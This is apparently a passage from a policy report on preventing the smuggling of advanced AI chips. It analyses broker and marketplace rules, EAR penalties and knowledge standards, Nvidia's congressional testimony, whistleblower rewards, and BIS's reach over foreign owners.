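Even a small share of the market is enough to supply smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled computing power makes up roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. The 29 percent that the five companies do not own is nearly ten times as much. It is also hard to tell who holds it, because Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of computing power to "Other" owners outside its main categories.

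C4ADS (2026) provides good evidence of small sales at the far end of the chain. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth an average of $268,000 each, less than the $400,000 price of a single server in the Malaysian order for 300 servers. A rule with a threshold of 100 servers would have missed nearly all such shipments unless it added them up. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as one item in a large mixed order from a regional reseller.

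Most of the chips in the known allegations did not start with small sellers. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases dominate Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions, and seven of the ten smaller cases involved at least 1,600 chips each. The table probably understates small deals, which are less likely to attract prosecutors or reporters. Still, matching either of the two large cases would take a great many deals of $268,000.

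In both large cases, the buyer reportedly got its hardware from a manufacturer. Prosecutors say the company in the Supermicro case then sent most of its servers to China through a network of brokers. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. A regulator that watched only the five largest owners would have missed both companies, and one that watched only small resellers would have found the servers too late. BIS would do better to follow up on each large sale to a buyer outside the top five and ask that buyer to report every resale, however small.

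### Licensed brokers

Brokers would be a natural place for a check, because every diversion known to Epoch AI in April 2026 had gone through a middleman. But the middleman is often part of the scheme. Liu reported in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that the buyer in the Malaysian case chose a broker over Nvidia's authorised distributors. Some middlemen are not chip dealers. Nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Grunewald and Fist.

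A licensing rule for brokers would therefore have to make unlicensed brokering an offence, as American law already does for weapons. Arms brokers must register with the State Department, but the rule generally covers a foreign broker working abroad only if an American owns or controls the business. A chip rule written the same way would not have covered the Malaysian broker.

BIS could still get honest sellers to comply. Suppose an AI start-up in Singapore fails, its liquidator wants to sell 40 servers within a month, and the highest bidder is an unknown trading company. Under a broker rule, the liquidator would send the servers to a licensed broker, who would scan the 320 GPUs, check who owns the trading company and hold the payment until the buyer confirmed receipt in the registry. The liquidator would probably comply, because it would gain nothing from smuggling and may be personally liable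 for breaking the law.

The evidence from gun sales suggests that many ordinary sellers would not comply if using a broker were a nuisance and nobody enforced the rule. Combining the broker requirement with something like a permit would help. Two companies that BIS had already checked could sell to each other directly and report the sale themselves. Everyone else would have to use a broker. Established cloud companies could then trade with each other without a broker, and brokers would mainly handle unfamiliar buyers.

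### Duties on online marketplaces

Online sales are a weak point in background checks for guns. In the 2015 survey, 45 percent of owners who had bought their latest gun online reported having no background check, according to Medical Xpress. A website that hosts the advertisement but never handles the gun has no federal duty to run one.

Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required American marketplaces to collect and verify the identity, bank details and tax number of high-volume sellers of new consumer products. The act does not cover used servers, but Congress could create a similar duty for controlled accelerators that applies from a seller's first sale. The marketplace would ask for each chip's serial number and check it against the registry before publishing the listing. It should keep the number hidden, because smugglers could copy it onto other chips.

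This would help honest buyers in the legal second-hand trade, who have no easy way to spot stolen or diverted servers. It would do little about sales inside China, where Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips. Selling the chips there is legal once they have arrived, so the platforms have no reason to remove the listings, and BIS has no power to make them do so.

Smugglers can also operate without a marketplace. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2024 a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a pitch on the messaging app WeChat for partners to help move Nvidia GPUs to China. A duty on public listings would not cover private messages, though it might make it harder for strangers to find each other.

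### Contract terms that bind later buyers

Manufacturers could act without waiting for a new rule. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the voluntary measures Grunewald and Fist recommend include contracts that bar customers from reselling chips and regular audits of distributors' sales records. A total ban on resale would leave honest owners with equipment they could not sell. A better term would allow resale if the owner told the manufacturer first and put the same term in its contract with the next buyer.

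A contract normally binds only the people who signed it. If the second owner leaves the term out when reselling, the third owner has promised nothing, and Nvidia can sue only the second owner. Nvidia could not use its patents to enforce the term either. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells that product, whatever the contract says about resale. Bankruptcy can also interrupt the chain of contracts, because a US bankruptcy trustee can often reject the failed company's contracts and leave the other side with a claim that nobody can pay.

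In practice, the manufacturer's main threat is to stop supplying. Dell has told Reuters that it may stop working with resellers that break export rules, according to TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*. That threat does little to deter a company that is selling off its last servers.

BIS could strengthen the terms by attaching them to export licences. A licence holder that resold servers without giving notice would then break export law as well as a contract. This would work best in the five countries where the November 2026 rule already requires licences for most buyers. Elsewhere, many sales need no licence, so BIS could not impose the terms this way.

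## Penalties and what a violator must have known

Suppose the Singaporean cloud company that sold 150 servers had to report the sale to BIS. It might file a week late, forget to file, mistype some serial numbers, or lie about the buyer. These four violations deserve very different punishments, but the maximum civil penalty under the EAR is the same for all of them.

### How the EAR treat each violation

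Draft section 743.7 would become part of the EAR, so the general penalties in BIS's *Part 764* would apply to it. Part 764 bans any failure to comply with a reporting or record-keeping requirement, which covers late and missing reports. It also bans false or misleading statements in any report the EAR require, which covers mistyped serial numbers as well as lies. Neither ban mentions intent, so BIS can bring a civil case without proving that the company meant to do anything wrong.

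A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful, which broadly means the person knew the conduct was illegal. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Someone who deliberately withheld a report could face the same charge as someone who filed a false one.

| Violation | Can BIS bring a civil case? | Can prosecutors bring a criminal case? | Likely response to a first violation |
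|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Yes | Only if the delay was wilful | No action or a warning letter |
| Missing report | Yes | Only if the omission was wilful | A warning letter, or a fine if there were obvious signs of smuggling |
| Careless error | Yes | No | No action or a warning letter |
| Deliberate lie | Yes | Yes, if the filer knew it was illegal | A large fine, a ban on exports or prosecution |

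A company can also break the rules after filing an accurate report. It must tell BIS in writing as soon as it receives information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a change in an important fact. If the seller reported that the servers were going to Johor and was later told by email that they were in Shenzhen, it would probably have to report that. Companies must also generally keep their export records for five years. Losing a purchase order is a violation, though BIS treats losses from floods, fires and malware as minor.

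The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every January, but it did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from publishing the October 2025 price index (Baker McKenzie, *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*, 2026). The 150 servers contain $30 million worth of H100s, so BIS could in theory seek $60 million for a report filed one day late.

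BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* suggests a warning letter or no action for most isolated, careless violations. BIS seeks a larger penalty when a company acted wilfully or recklessly, when managers knew, when the violation harmed national security, or when the company found a significant violation and chose not to disclose it. It seeks a smaller one when a company fixed the problem, cooperated unusually well, or would probably have received a licence anyway. The company's size, its record and the quality of its compliance programme can raise or lower the penalty.

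In a settlement, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction, so 150 wrong serial numbers in one report would probably lead to one charge. When calculating a penalty involving a lease, it normally uses the value of the lease instead of the equipment. A company that leased out servers for a small sum could therefore face a much lower maximum penalty than one that sold them.

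BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in some or all goods subject to the EAR. This could hurt a server reseller more than a fine would.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a person "knows" a fact if they are certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out. For example, a seller might not know for certain that a three-week-old Malaysian company is a front for a Chinese buyer. But if the money comes from a bank in Shenzhen and the seller tells its staff to stop asking questions, BIS could argue that the seller knew.

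Knowledge matters most when a company helps with a transaction that someone else has made illegal. Part 764 bans selling, transporting, financing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A manufacturer that repairs a smuggled server breaks this rule if it knows the server was smuggled.

BIS uses the phrase "reason to know" in two ways, which causes some confusion. In the EAR's definition, it is a variant of "knowledge", so it still requires awareness of a high probability. In the penalty guidance, it has its everyday meaning of what a company should have discovered with reasonable care, but it affects only how severely BIS responds. The guidance expressly leaves the legal definition unchanged.

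### Why it can pay not to ask

Grunewald and Fist argue that these rules encourage exporters to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. An exporter commits a crime only if it acts wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. An exporter that makes the minimum checks is therefore fairly safe, and if it looks further, it may find something that makes it lose the sale.

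The EAR's other duties add to this incentive. A company that learns that its servers have gone to China must stop servicing them and may have to correct what it told BIS. If it never finds out, it can carry on as before. BIS's guidance treats designing a business arrangement to avoid knowing as an aggravating factor, but distinguishes this from an arrangement that has a legitimate purpose and happens to hide the facts. Selling through layers of distributors usually has a legitimate purpose, so the aggravating factor is hard to apply to a chip company that sells this way.

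Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald and Fist accept that the company could lose foreign markets because of smuggling if BIS extended its restrictions to more countries, and in November 2026 BIS extended them to five. Nvidia therefore has a reason to care about smuggling, but a single reseller has much less of one, because it keeps all the profit from a suspicious sale while the whole industry bears the cost of tighter rules.

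### What Jensen Huang said Nvidia knew

Jensen Huang's evidence to Congress in December 2026 shows how much can depend on the difference between what happened and what a company believed. In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In his statement for the Senate Banking Committee two days later, he said instead, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version.

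At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He said the "leakages" occurred after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China.

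Senator Andy Kim pressed Jensen Huang on companies that rent out computing power, including to users who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that "knowing your end users is a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Senators disputed several parts of this account. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said it was apparent to most of them that diversion had taken place. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he earlier denied there was evidence of smuggling, and when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. She said some of those chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Pete Ricketts told Huang he did not believe a word Huang said, but that exchange was mainly about what Huang had told Nvidia's board about his personal relationships.

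None of this established that Nvidia had broken the law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But House Republicans said that Huang, in his interview on 1 December, could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling to the company (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Huang's attitude to security risks "willful blindness", which is close to the EAR's language on deliberately avoiding facts.

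A transfer-reporting rule would let BIS ask whether a company filed an accurate report of a particular sale. That question is easier to answer than what Huang or anyone else believed, which the rule would not settle.

### A duty to ask

BIS could give sellers a reason to look into warning signs by charging those who ignore them with "knowing" violations. Staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee recommended this in December 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist. It may not require a new rule, since the definition of knowledge already covers a seller who consciously disregards facts. But it would not catch a seller who never collected any facts.

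A broader standard would make sellers liable for what they *should* have known. If a reasonable distributor would have asked why a company with no staff needed 150 servers, BIS could penalise a distributor that didn't ask. However, a sale looks more suspicious after the chips have turned up in Shenzhen. Distributors might refuse honest new companies in Malaysia or Indonesia because they could not tell how much checking BIS would later consider reasonable.

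BIS could avoid some of that uncertainty by listing the questions a seller has to ask. For a large sale, the seller might have to find out who owns the buyer, who is paying and where the servers will run, then confirm some weeks later that the servers are still there. Skipping a question would be a violation whatever the seller believed. But a smuggler can prepare the answers, as the broker in the 2,400-GPU case did by renting space in a data centre, and a seller could meet the requirement by recording answers it did not believe.

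The best approach is probably to require every seller to ask the questions and to hold large distributors responsible for implausible answers. A small reseller needs a clear list more than a large distributor does, because the distributor can afford staff who can recognize a suspicious order. The general idea has some support in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule so that chipmakers check their customers adequately.

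BIS can also tell a company in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer, after which the company can hardly claim ignorance. Nvidia says that it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and that it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all the "is informed" letters BIS has issued since January 2025. A chip registry could help BIS decide when to send one, for example by showing that a new company's purchases were growing unusually fast.

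### How large a penalty has to be

A simple way to judge a penalty is to compare its expected cost with the profit from breaking the rule:

**Expected penalty = probability of having to pay × size of penalty**

Smuggling stops being profitable, on average, when the expected penalty equals the profit. The probability at which this happens is the break-even rate:

**Break-even rate = profit ÷ penalty**

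Suppose a smuggler buys the 150 servers, containing $30 million worth of chips, and makes $6 million by reselling them in China. The profit figure is illustrative, since press reports give conflicting impressions of how much smugglers earn. If caught, the smuggler keeps the $6 million but has to pay the penalty.

| Penalty | Amount | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| One flat fine at the current fixed maximum | $374,474 | None, because the smuggler profits even if always caught |
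| $10,000 for each of the 1,200 chips | $12 million | 50% |
| Twice the transaction value | $60 million | 10% |
| Loss of future supply, for a reseller that expects $20 million in future profits | $20 million | 30% |
| Loss of future supply, for a shell company with no future business | $0 | None |

A flat fine works much better for late reports than for smuggling. The Census Bureau can charge exporters up to $1,740 a day for late trade filings, with a maximum of $17,412. If a company saved $500 in staff time by not filing a transfer report, a $17,412 fine would outweigh the saving even if BIS caught only 3 percent of missing reports.

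A fine per chip is easy to calculate and works when there is no sale price, as with a gift or an unexplained loss. But a $10,000 fine is more than an A100 is worth and less than half the price of an H100, so BIS would need different rates for different chips. A penalty of twice the transaction value rises with the chip's price. A smuggler could understate the price on the invoice, though BIS can use the market value if it cannot establish the real price.

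With that penalty, the break-even rate is half the profit margin, whatever the size of the order. It is 10 percent for a 20 percent margin and 25 percent for a 50 percent margin. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light, but a case that appears in the press may never lead to a fine. If BIS could prove who was responsible in half of the known cases and collect the money in a fifth of those, smugglers would pay in only 2.5 percent of all cases. The expected penalty would be $1.5 million, against a profit of $6 million.

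If smugglers or their suppliers have to pay in only 2.5 percent of cases, BIS would need a $240 million penalty to remove the profit. That is four times the legal maximum for this sale, and a shell company could not pay it. Raising the probability of payment is therefore more promising than raising the maximum. A reporting rule could help because BIS could penalise an established distributor for a missing report without tracing the chips to China. If smugglers or their suppliers had to pay in 10 percent of cases, the existing maximum would be enough in this example.

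The same arithmetic applies to a distributor deciding whether to serve a suspicious buyer. Suppose it would earn $1.5 million on the sale and risks a $60 million penalty. If BIS has to prove knowledge, the distributor might put the risk at 1 percent and go ahead, because the expected penalty is only $600,000. If BIS only has to prove that the distributor skipped a required question, the risk might be 5 percent. The expected penalty would then be $3 million, more than the distributor would earn on the sale.

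Cutting off a company's supply spares BIS from having to collect money abroad, but BIS may hesitate to do this to a cloud company whose customers depend on new servers. Some smugglers will also take risks that are not worth taking by this arithmetic, because they overestimate their chances of escaping punishment. Prison may deter the people behind a shell company better than a fine on the company, if prosecutors can reach them.

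### Letting companies correct mistakes

A company that finds its own violation can report it to BIS through a voluntary self-disclosure. For a minor violation, the company can send a short account, and it can combine all its minor violations from the previous quarter in one submission. BIS closes these cases within 60 days with a no-action or warning letter, according to *Export regulations revised to encourage self disclosures*. For a significant violation, the company first sends a brief notice and then has 180 days to provide a full account.

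Disclosure counts toward leniency only if BIS receives it before the government has learned of the violation from someone else and opened an inquiry. BIS decides how much credit to give and can still refer the case to prosecutors. BIS has also made it riskier not to disclose. In January 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, warned that companies choosing not to disclose risked "concrete costs", according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. BIS added that policy to its penalty guidance in September 2024.

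Penalties in two past settlements differed widely relative to the value of the goods. The chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries disclosed a violation caused by a data-entry error and paid about 3 percent of the value of the goods. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid about twice the value of the goods in a case that involved deliberately rerouted shipments. Much of the difference presumably reflects what the companies did, so it does not show how much disclosure alone reduces a penalty.

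The usual objection to harsh penalties, that they frighten honest companies out of correcting their mistakes, applies to penalties for violations that companies disclose, not for those they conceal. Suppose a cloud company discovers that it never reported the sale of 20 servers containing $4 million worth of H100s. If it stays silent, it has a 5 percent chance of an $8 million penalty, or $400,000 on average. If disclosure brings only a warning letter, the company should disclose, and a higher penalty for silence would give it more reason to. But if BIS fined companies $1 million for violations they had disclosed themselves, the company would lose less on average by staying silent.

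The objection is stronger when a company cannot predict how BIS will treat it. BIS could therefore promise not to penalise any honest error in a transfer report that the company corrects within five business days of finding it, the time the NRC allows for correcting its records. The promise should not cover a sale to a prohibited buyer, or a correction filed after inspectors have asked about the chips. Companies should send corrections to the registry straight away, even if they save the formal disclosure for the end of the quarter, because the registry could otherwise be wrong for three months.

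Harsh penalties can also discourage companies from looking for mistakes. BIS penalises a company for hiding a significant violation that it has found, but a company that never checks its records avoids this penalty. A yearly stock statement would remove the advantage of not checking, because every owner would have to compare its chips with the registry. In the first year, BIS could offer an amnesty for gaps in old paperwork, so that owners did not invent transfers to fill them.

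### Paying insiders to report violations

Employees often know about a false report long before BIS does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward them for reporting export violations. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would give someone whose original information led to a fine of more than $1 million 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Foreigners could also claim rewards, and employees could sue an employer that retaliated.

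The Senate passed its version unanimously in May 2026, according to Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket. As of June, the House had not acted on the Senate bill. Some export-control proposals may go into the annual defence bill at the end of 2026.

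The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Grunewald and Fist report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. The programme has contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties, though some of those cases might have succeeded without a tip. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* predicts that the new programme will also pay for itself from fines.

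A $60 million penalty over the 150 servers would bring an informant between $6 million and $18 million. That might persuade a warehouse manager in Johor to speak up, even at some personal risk. But the reward depends on the money BIS collects, so a tip about a shell company with no assets would earn nothing. Penalties for most late and missing reports would also fall below the $1 million minimum. So the programme would work best against established companies, and BIS might need to offer smaller, fixed rewards for serial numbers that help it find smuggled chips.

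Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can when someone defrauds the government. Such lawsuits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the federal fraud law in fiscal year 2022. The Justice Department could take over a case or leave the individual to pursue it alone, so a shortage of BIS staff would not necessarily stop a case.

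Rewards would also affect whether companies correct their own mistakes. An employee who might earn millions has a reason to go to BIS before telling a manager, and if BIS then opened an inquiry, the company would lose its credit for voluntary disclosure. Honest companies might not learn of problems they would have fixed. BIS could give a company a short period to disclose after an employee raises a problem internally, and still let the employee claim a reward.

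## Applying the duty to owners outside the United States

Many of the owners who would have to file transfer reports are foreign companies with no office in the United States. BIS claims authority over them because it regulates the chip, whoever owns it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes US government guidance telling foreign companies that "the law follows the goods". Because BIS cannot easily fine or arrest these owners, whether they file depends on what else it can do to them.

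### How the law follows a chip

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company sells 150 H100 servers to an Indonesian one, and neither has an American owner. Nvidia designed the chips in California, but a factory in Taiwan made them and another assembled the servers, so the servers have never been in the United States.

BIS would first ask whether the servers are "subject to the EAR". Goods made in the United States remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. For foreign-made goods, the answer often depends on the foreign direct product rules, which BIS gathered into section 734.9 of the EAR in a notice in the Federal Register (2022). BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out each rule as a combination of the American technology or software used, the resulting foreign product, and the product's destination or user.

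According to Compute Law Blog's summary, the rule for advanced computing covers foreign-made items that reach the performance levels in 3A090 or 4A090 and are the direct product of certain American technology. The H100 meets both conditions. Since the rule now covers every destination, the servers are subject to the EAR in both Malaysia and Indonesia.

The sale is a reexport because the servers cross a border. Indonesia is one of the five countries in BIS's November 2026 rule, so the Malaysian company needs a licence unless its customer is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. Even if the customer were in a country where no licence was needed, the servers would be subject to the EAR, and BIS could still ask for a report.

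The Malaysian company may not know any of this. The EAR include a model certificate, which CustomsMobile reproduces, that a supplier can use to tell a customer that later transactions in a foreign-made item may fall under these rules. BIS could add a sentence to it about transfer reports, so that each new owner would receive notice of the duty with the delivery papers.

### Whether BIS already has the authority

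Convergence Analysis wrote in April 2024 that global transfer reporting would need a "drastic expansion" of the foreign direct product rule. At the time, the United States already required American organisations to report transfers of military technology, but it had never enforced such a duty on transfers between two foreign organisations. The rule's scope then supported the argument, because it covered foreign-made AI chips only if they were going to certain countries, or to companies with parents in some of those countries. Many sales between foreign firms therefore fell outside the EAR.

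Grunewald and Fist's view that existing powers are enough is easier to defend because their draft applies only to items already subject to the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the act, as BIS noted in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China.

Events since 2024 support Grunewald and Fist's view. In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). BIS abandoned that rule four months later, but the foreign direct product rule has worldwide scope today. BIS has therefore largely made the expansion that Convergence Analysis thought necessary, and it did so by regulation, without a new law.

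BIS has also set some precedents for requiring reports from abroad. A 2025 rule requires quarterly reports on chip manufacturing, which come mostly from factories in Asia, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. Data centres abroad that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

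These duties come with a benefit, such as permission to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Draft section 743.7 would also bind companies that have not asked BIS for anything. Part of it also goes beyond the three kinds of movement that BIS regulates. If the Indonesian company moved its servers from Jakarta to its own building in Batam, it would have to file a report, but the move would not be a reexport, and it would be an in-country transfer only if the end user or end use changed. BIS would have to argue that it needed the new address to enforce its other rules. That argument would probably succeed, because the act is broad and leaves little room for challenges in court.

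Congress could remove the doubt. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department monitor chips after export and collect data from exporters. A House committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. But a power to collect data from exporters would not clearly cover a Malaysian company that bought its servers from someone else.

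Convergence Analysis made a stronger case about allied objections and money. It noted that a president can order BIS to create a registry but generally cannot fund one without Congress.

### Ranking the means of pressure

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without another government's help, but foreign courts generally refuse to collect it. For a criminal case, the Justice Department has to get the suspect to the United States. Extradition treaties usually cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, and failing to send a form to BIS would rarely be a crime in the other country. The United States has no extradition treaty with Indonesia.

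The table ranks the alternatives by how useful they would be against a foreign company that has not filed a report.

| Rank | Means of pressure | Whom it reaches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal of future chips | Cloud companies and resellers that keep buying | One-time buyers, and firms that can buy used or smuggled chips |
| 2 | Licence conditions | Buyers that need a licence | Sales that need no licence, and buyers that already have all the chips they want |
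| 3 | Entity List | Any foreign company BIS can name | New companies with the same owners |
| 4 | Denial order | Companies and individuals that deal in American goods | People willing to trade under another name |
| 5 | Local prosecution | People and property in the country | Governments that are unwilling to act or have no suitable offence |
| 6 | Contract terms | The seller's own customer | Everyone who buys from that customer |

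Refusing future chips comes first because a supplier can match the response to the offence. If the Malaysian company had not reported its last sale, Nvidia or a server builder could hold the company's next order until it did. A company that had forgotten could file the report and lose only a few days, while one that stayed silent to hide something would lose its whole supply. BIS would have to require this of every supplier, or the company could switch to a less careful one.

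The Entity List is more powerful but too severe a response to a missing form. A listing restricts supplies of goods subject to the EAR from all sellers, including foreign ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* points out that BIS does not need to prove a violation first. BIS should reserve the list for companies that refuse to answer questions about missing chips. But while the affiliates rule is suspended, the same owners can avoid a listing by setting up a new company.

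A denial order can name individuals, so a director cannot escape it just by moving to another firm. BIS can also issue a temporary order, for up to 180 days at a time, to prevent an imminent violation. It could use one when servers are about to leave a warehouse, but it would first have to learn about them.

Local prosecution ranks low because BIS does not control it, but it can reach the people behind a shell company. Singapore charged three people with fraud in February 2025, in a case that news media linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to a Reuters report that Grunewald and Fist cite. The three allegedly deceived server suppliers, which is a crime in Singapore regardless of American export law. A foreign buyer that gave a seller false details for a transfer report might face a similar charge, but one that sent no report to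 BIS probably would not.

BIS also has some unused leverage over companies that already hold chips. After it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it left unclear whether Chinese-owned firms outside China still needed licences, and American companies may have sold them an unknown number of chips. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that BIS's later guidance lets firms that bought chips without a licence keep running them until further notice. BIS could make that permission conditional on firms declaring the chips' serial numbers and locations. If a firm refused, BIS could forbid suppliers to repair its chips, though it could not switch them off.

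### Buyers that never need another chip

Withholding future deliveries, the top-ranked means of pressure, fails against a buyer that wants only one. BIS could split the Indonesian company's 150 servers into five deliveries of 30 and check each one before allowing the next. If the company diverted the first 30, it would lose the other 120. But a company willing to wait could divert all 150 after the last delivery.

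A deposit would still work after the last delivery. The buyer would leave money with an American bank and get it back after some years of accurate reports. In the example used earlier for penalties, a smuggler made $6 million by reselling 150 servers in China. If BIS detected half of such diversions, a $12 million deposit would cancel the profit on average:

**0.5 × $12 million = $6 million**

That is 40 percent of the price of the chips, which few honest start-ups could spare. BIS would also need clear authority to keep the money, most simply through a licence condition. So a deposit makes sense only for large purchases by new companies with no other business to lose.

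### Conditions on H200 sales to China

BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China tests how much pressure licence conditions can exert. It covers the Nvidia H200 (an H100 with faster memory) and chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter gets case-by-case review only if it certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

Some conditions apply before the chips leave. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The total number of chips of a model shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS can check these conditions while it has access to the goods, or at least to the exporter's records.

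Other requirements depend on the buyer. The Chinese company must screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips remotely, and the application must describe its screening and physical security. The application must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parents have their headquarters there. The exporter has to collect this information, so BIS learns about a foreign company's customers without imposing a reporting duty on that company. But the list is part of the application, so it becomes outdated when the buyer takes on a new customer.

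The rule is stricter about later movements. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to reexport these chips to China or transfer them within the country. A Chinese buyer that wanted to sell its H200s to another Chinese company would need a licence it was unlikely to get, so it would have little reason to tell BIS about the sale.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS has "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China. The H200 has no remote off switch, and the threat to stop future sales means little to a company that can buy hundreds of thousands of chips at once. IAPS also doubts that BIS could detect a violation such as renting chips to a prohibited user.

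The rule's cap allows purchases of that size. CNAS (2026) estimates that Nvidia has sold about two million H200s and assumes that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. The cap would be half of that, or 850,000. BIS could still refuse a very large order or split it up, so sales may fall below the cap.

Actual sales seem to have been much smaller. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that China and Hong Kong had bought "a small quantity of chips" and that there had been "very few shipments" relative to the licences BIS had approved. He said buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase but did not say whether any had taken place, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

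Small sales weaken part of IAPS's objection, because a company that has received only a few chips still wants more, but they do not help with detection. BIS would learn more from the licences if it released each new shipment only after inspecting the previous one and matching its serial numbers.

### BIS's budget and overseas staff

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025, of which about $55 million went to export enforcement. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026. Congress passed an increase that included at least $10 million for enforcing end-use and end-user restrictions on 3A090 chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That $10 million is a third of the price of the chips in the 150 servers. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, more than double the 2025 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap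 between BIS's resources and its workload.

More funding would not quickly give BIS more inspectors abroad. Adding to the six officers in East, South and Southeast Asia would require diplomatic postings and the consent of host governments, and the new officers would still cover everything from chips to machine tools. For most foreign transfers, BIS would have to rely on the reports themselves and on what suppliers and local authorities told it.

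Grunewald and Fist argue that better enforcement could pay for itself. If BIS penalised the smuggling of 2,100 H100s a year at twice their $30,000 price, the fines would come to $126 million, slightly more than the funding increase requested for 2026. But this assumes that BIS imposes the maximum penalty and collects it, and fines may be hard to collect because many of the companies involved are abroad. The fines also go to the federal government rather than directly to BIS, so Congress would still have to give BIS the money.

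### Foreign privacy and secrecy laws

Most of a transfer report is about machines and companies, which privacy laws generally do not protect, but those laws do cover the names of beneficial owners and contact people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so a German company could not rely on an American reporting duty. It could argue instead that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its chip supply. It would also need a legal ground for sending the data to an American agency, and the regulation's exceptions for such transfers are narrow.

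Secrecy laws can also block the rest of the report. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. A Chinese buyer of H200s might therefore need Beijing's permission to tell BIS where the chips are. Swiss law makes it a crime to reveal business secrets to foreign authorities, with some exceptions.

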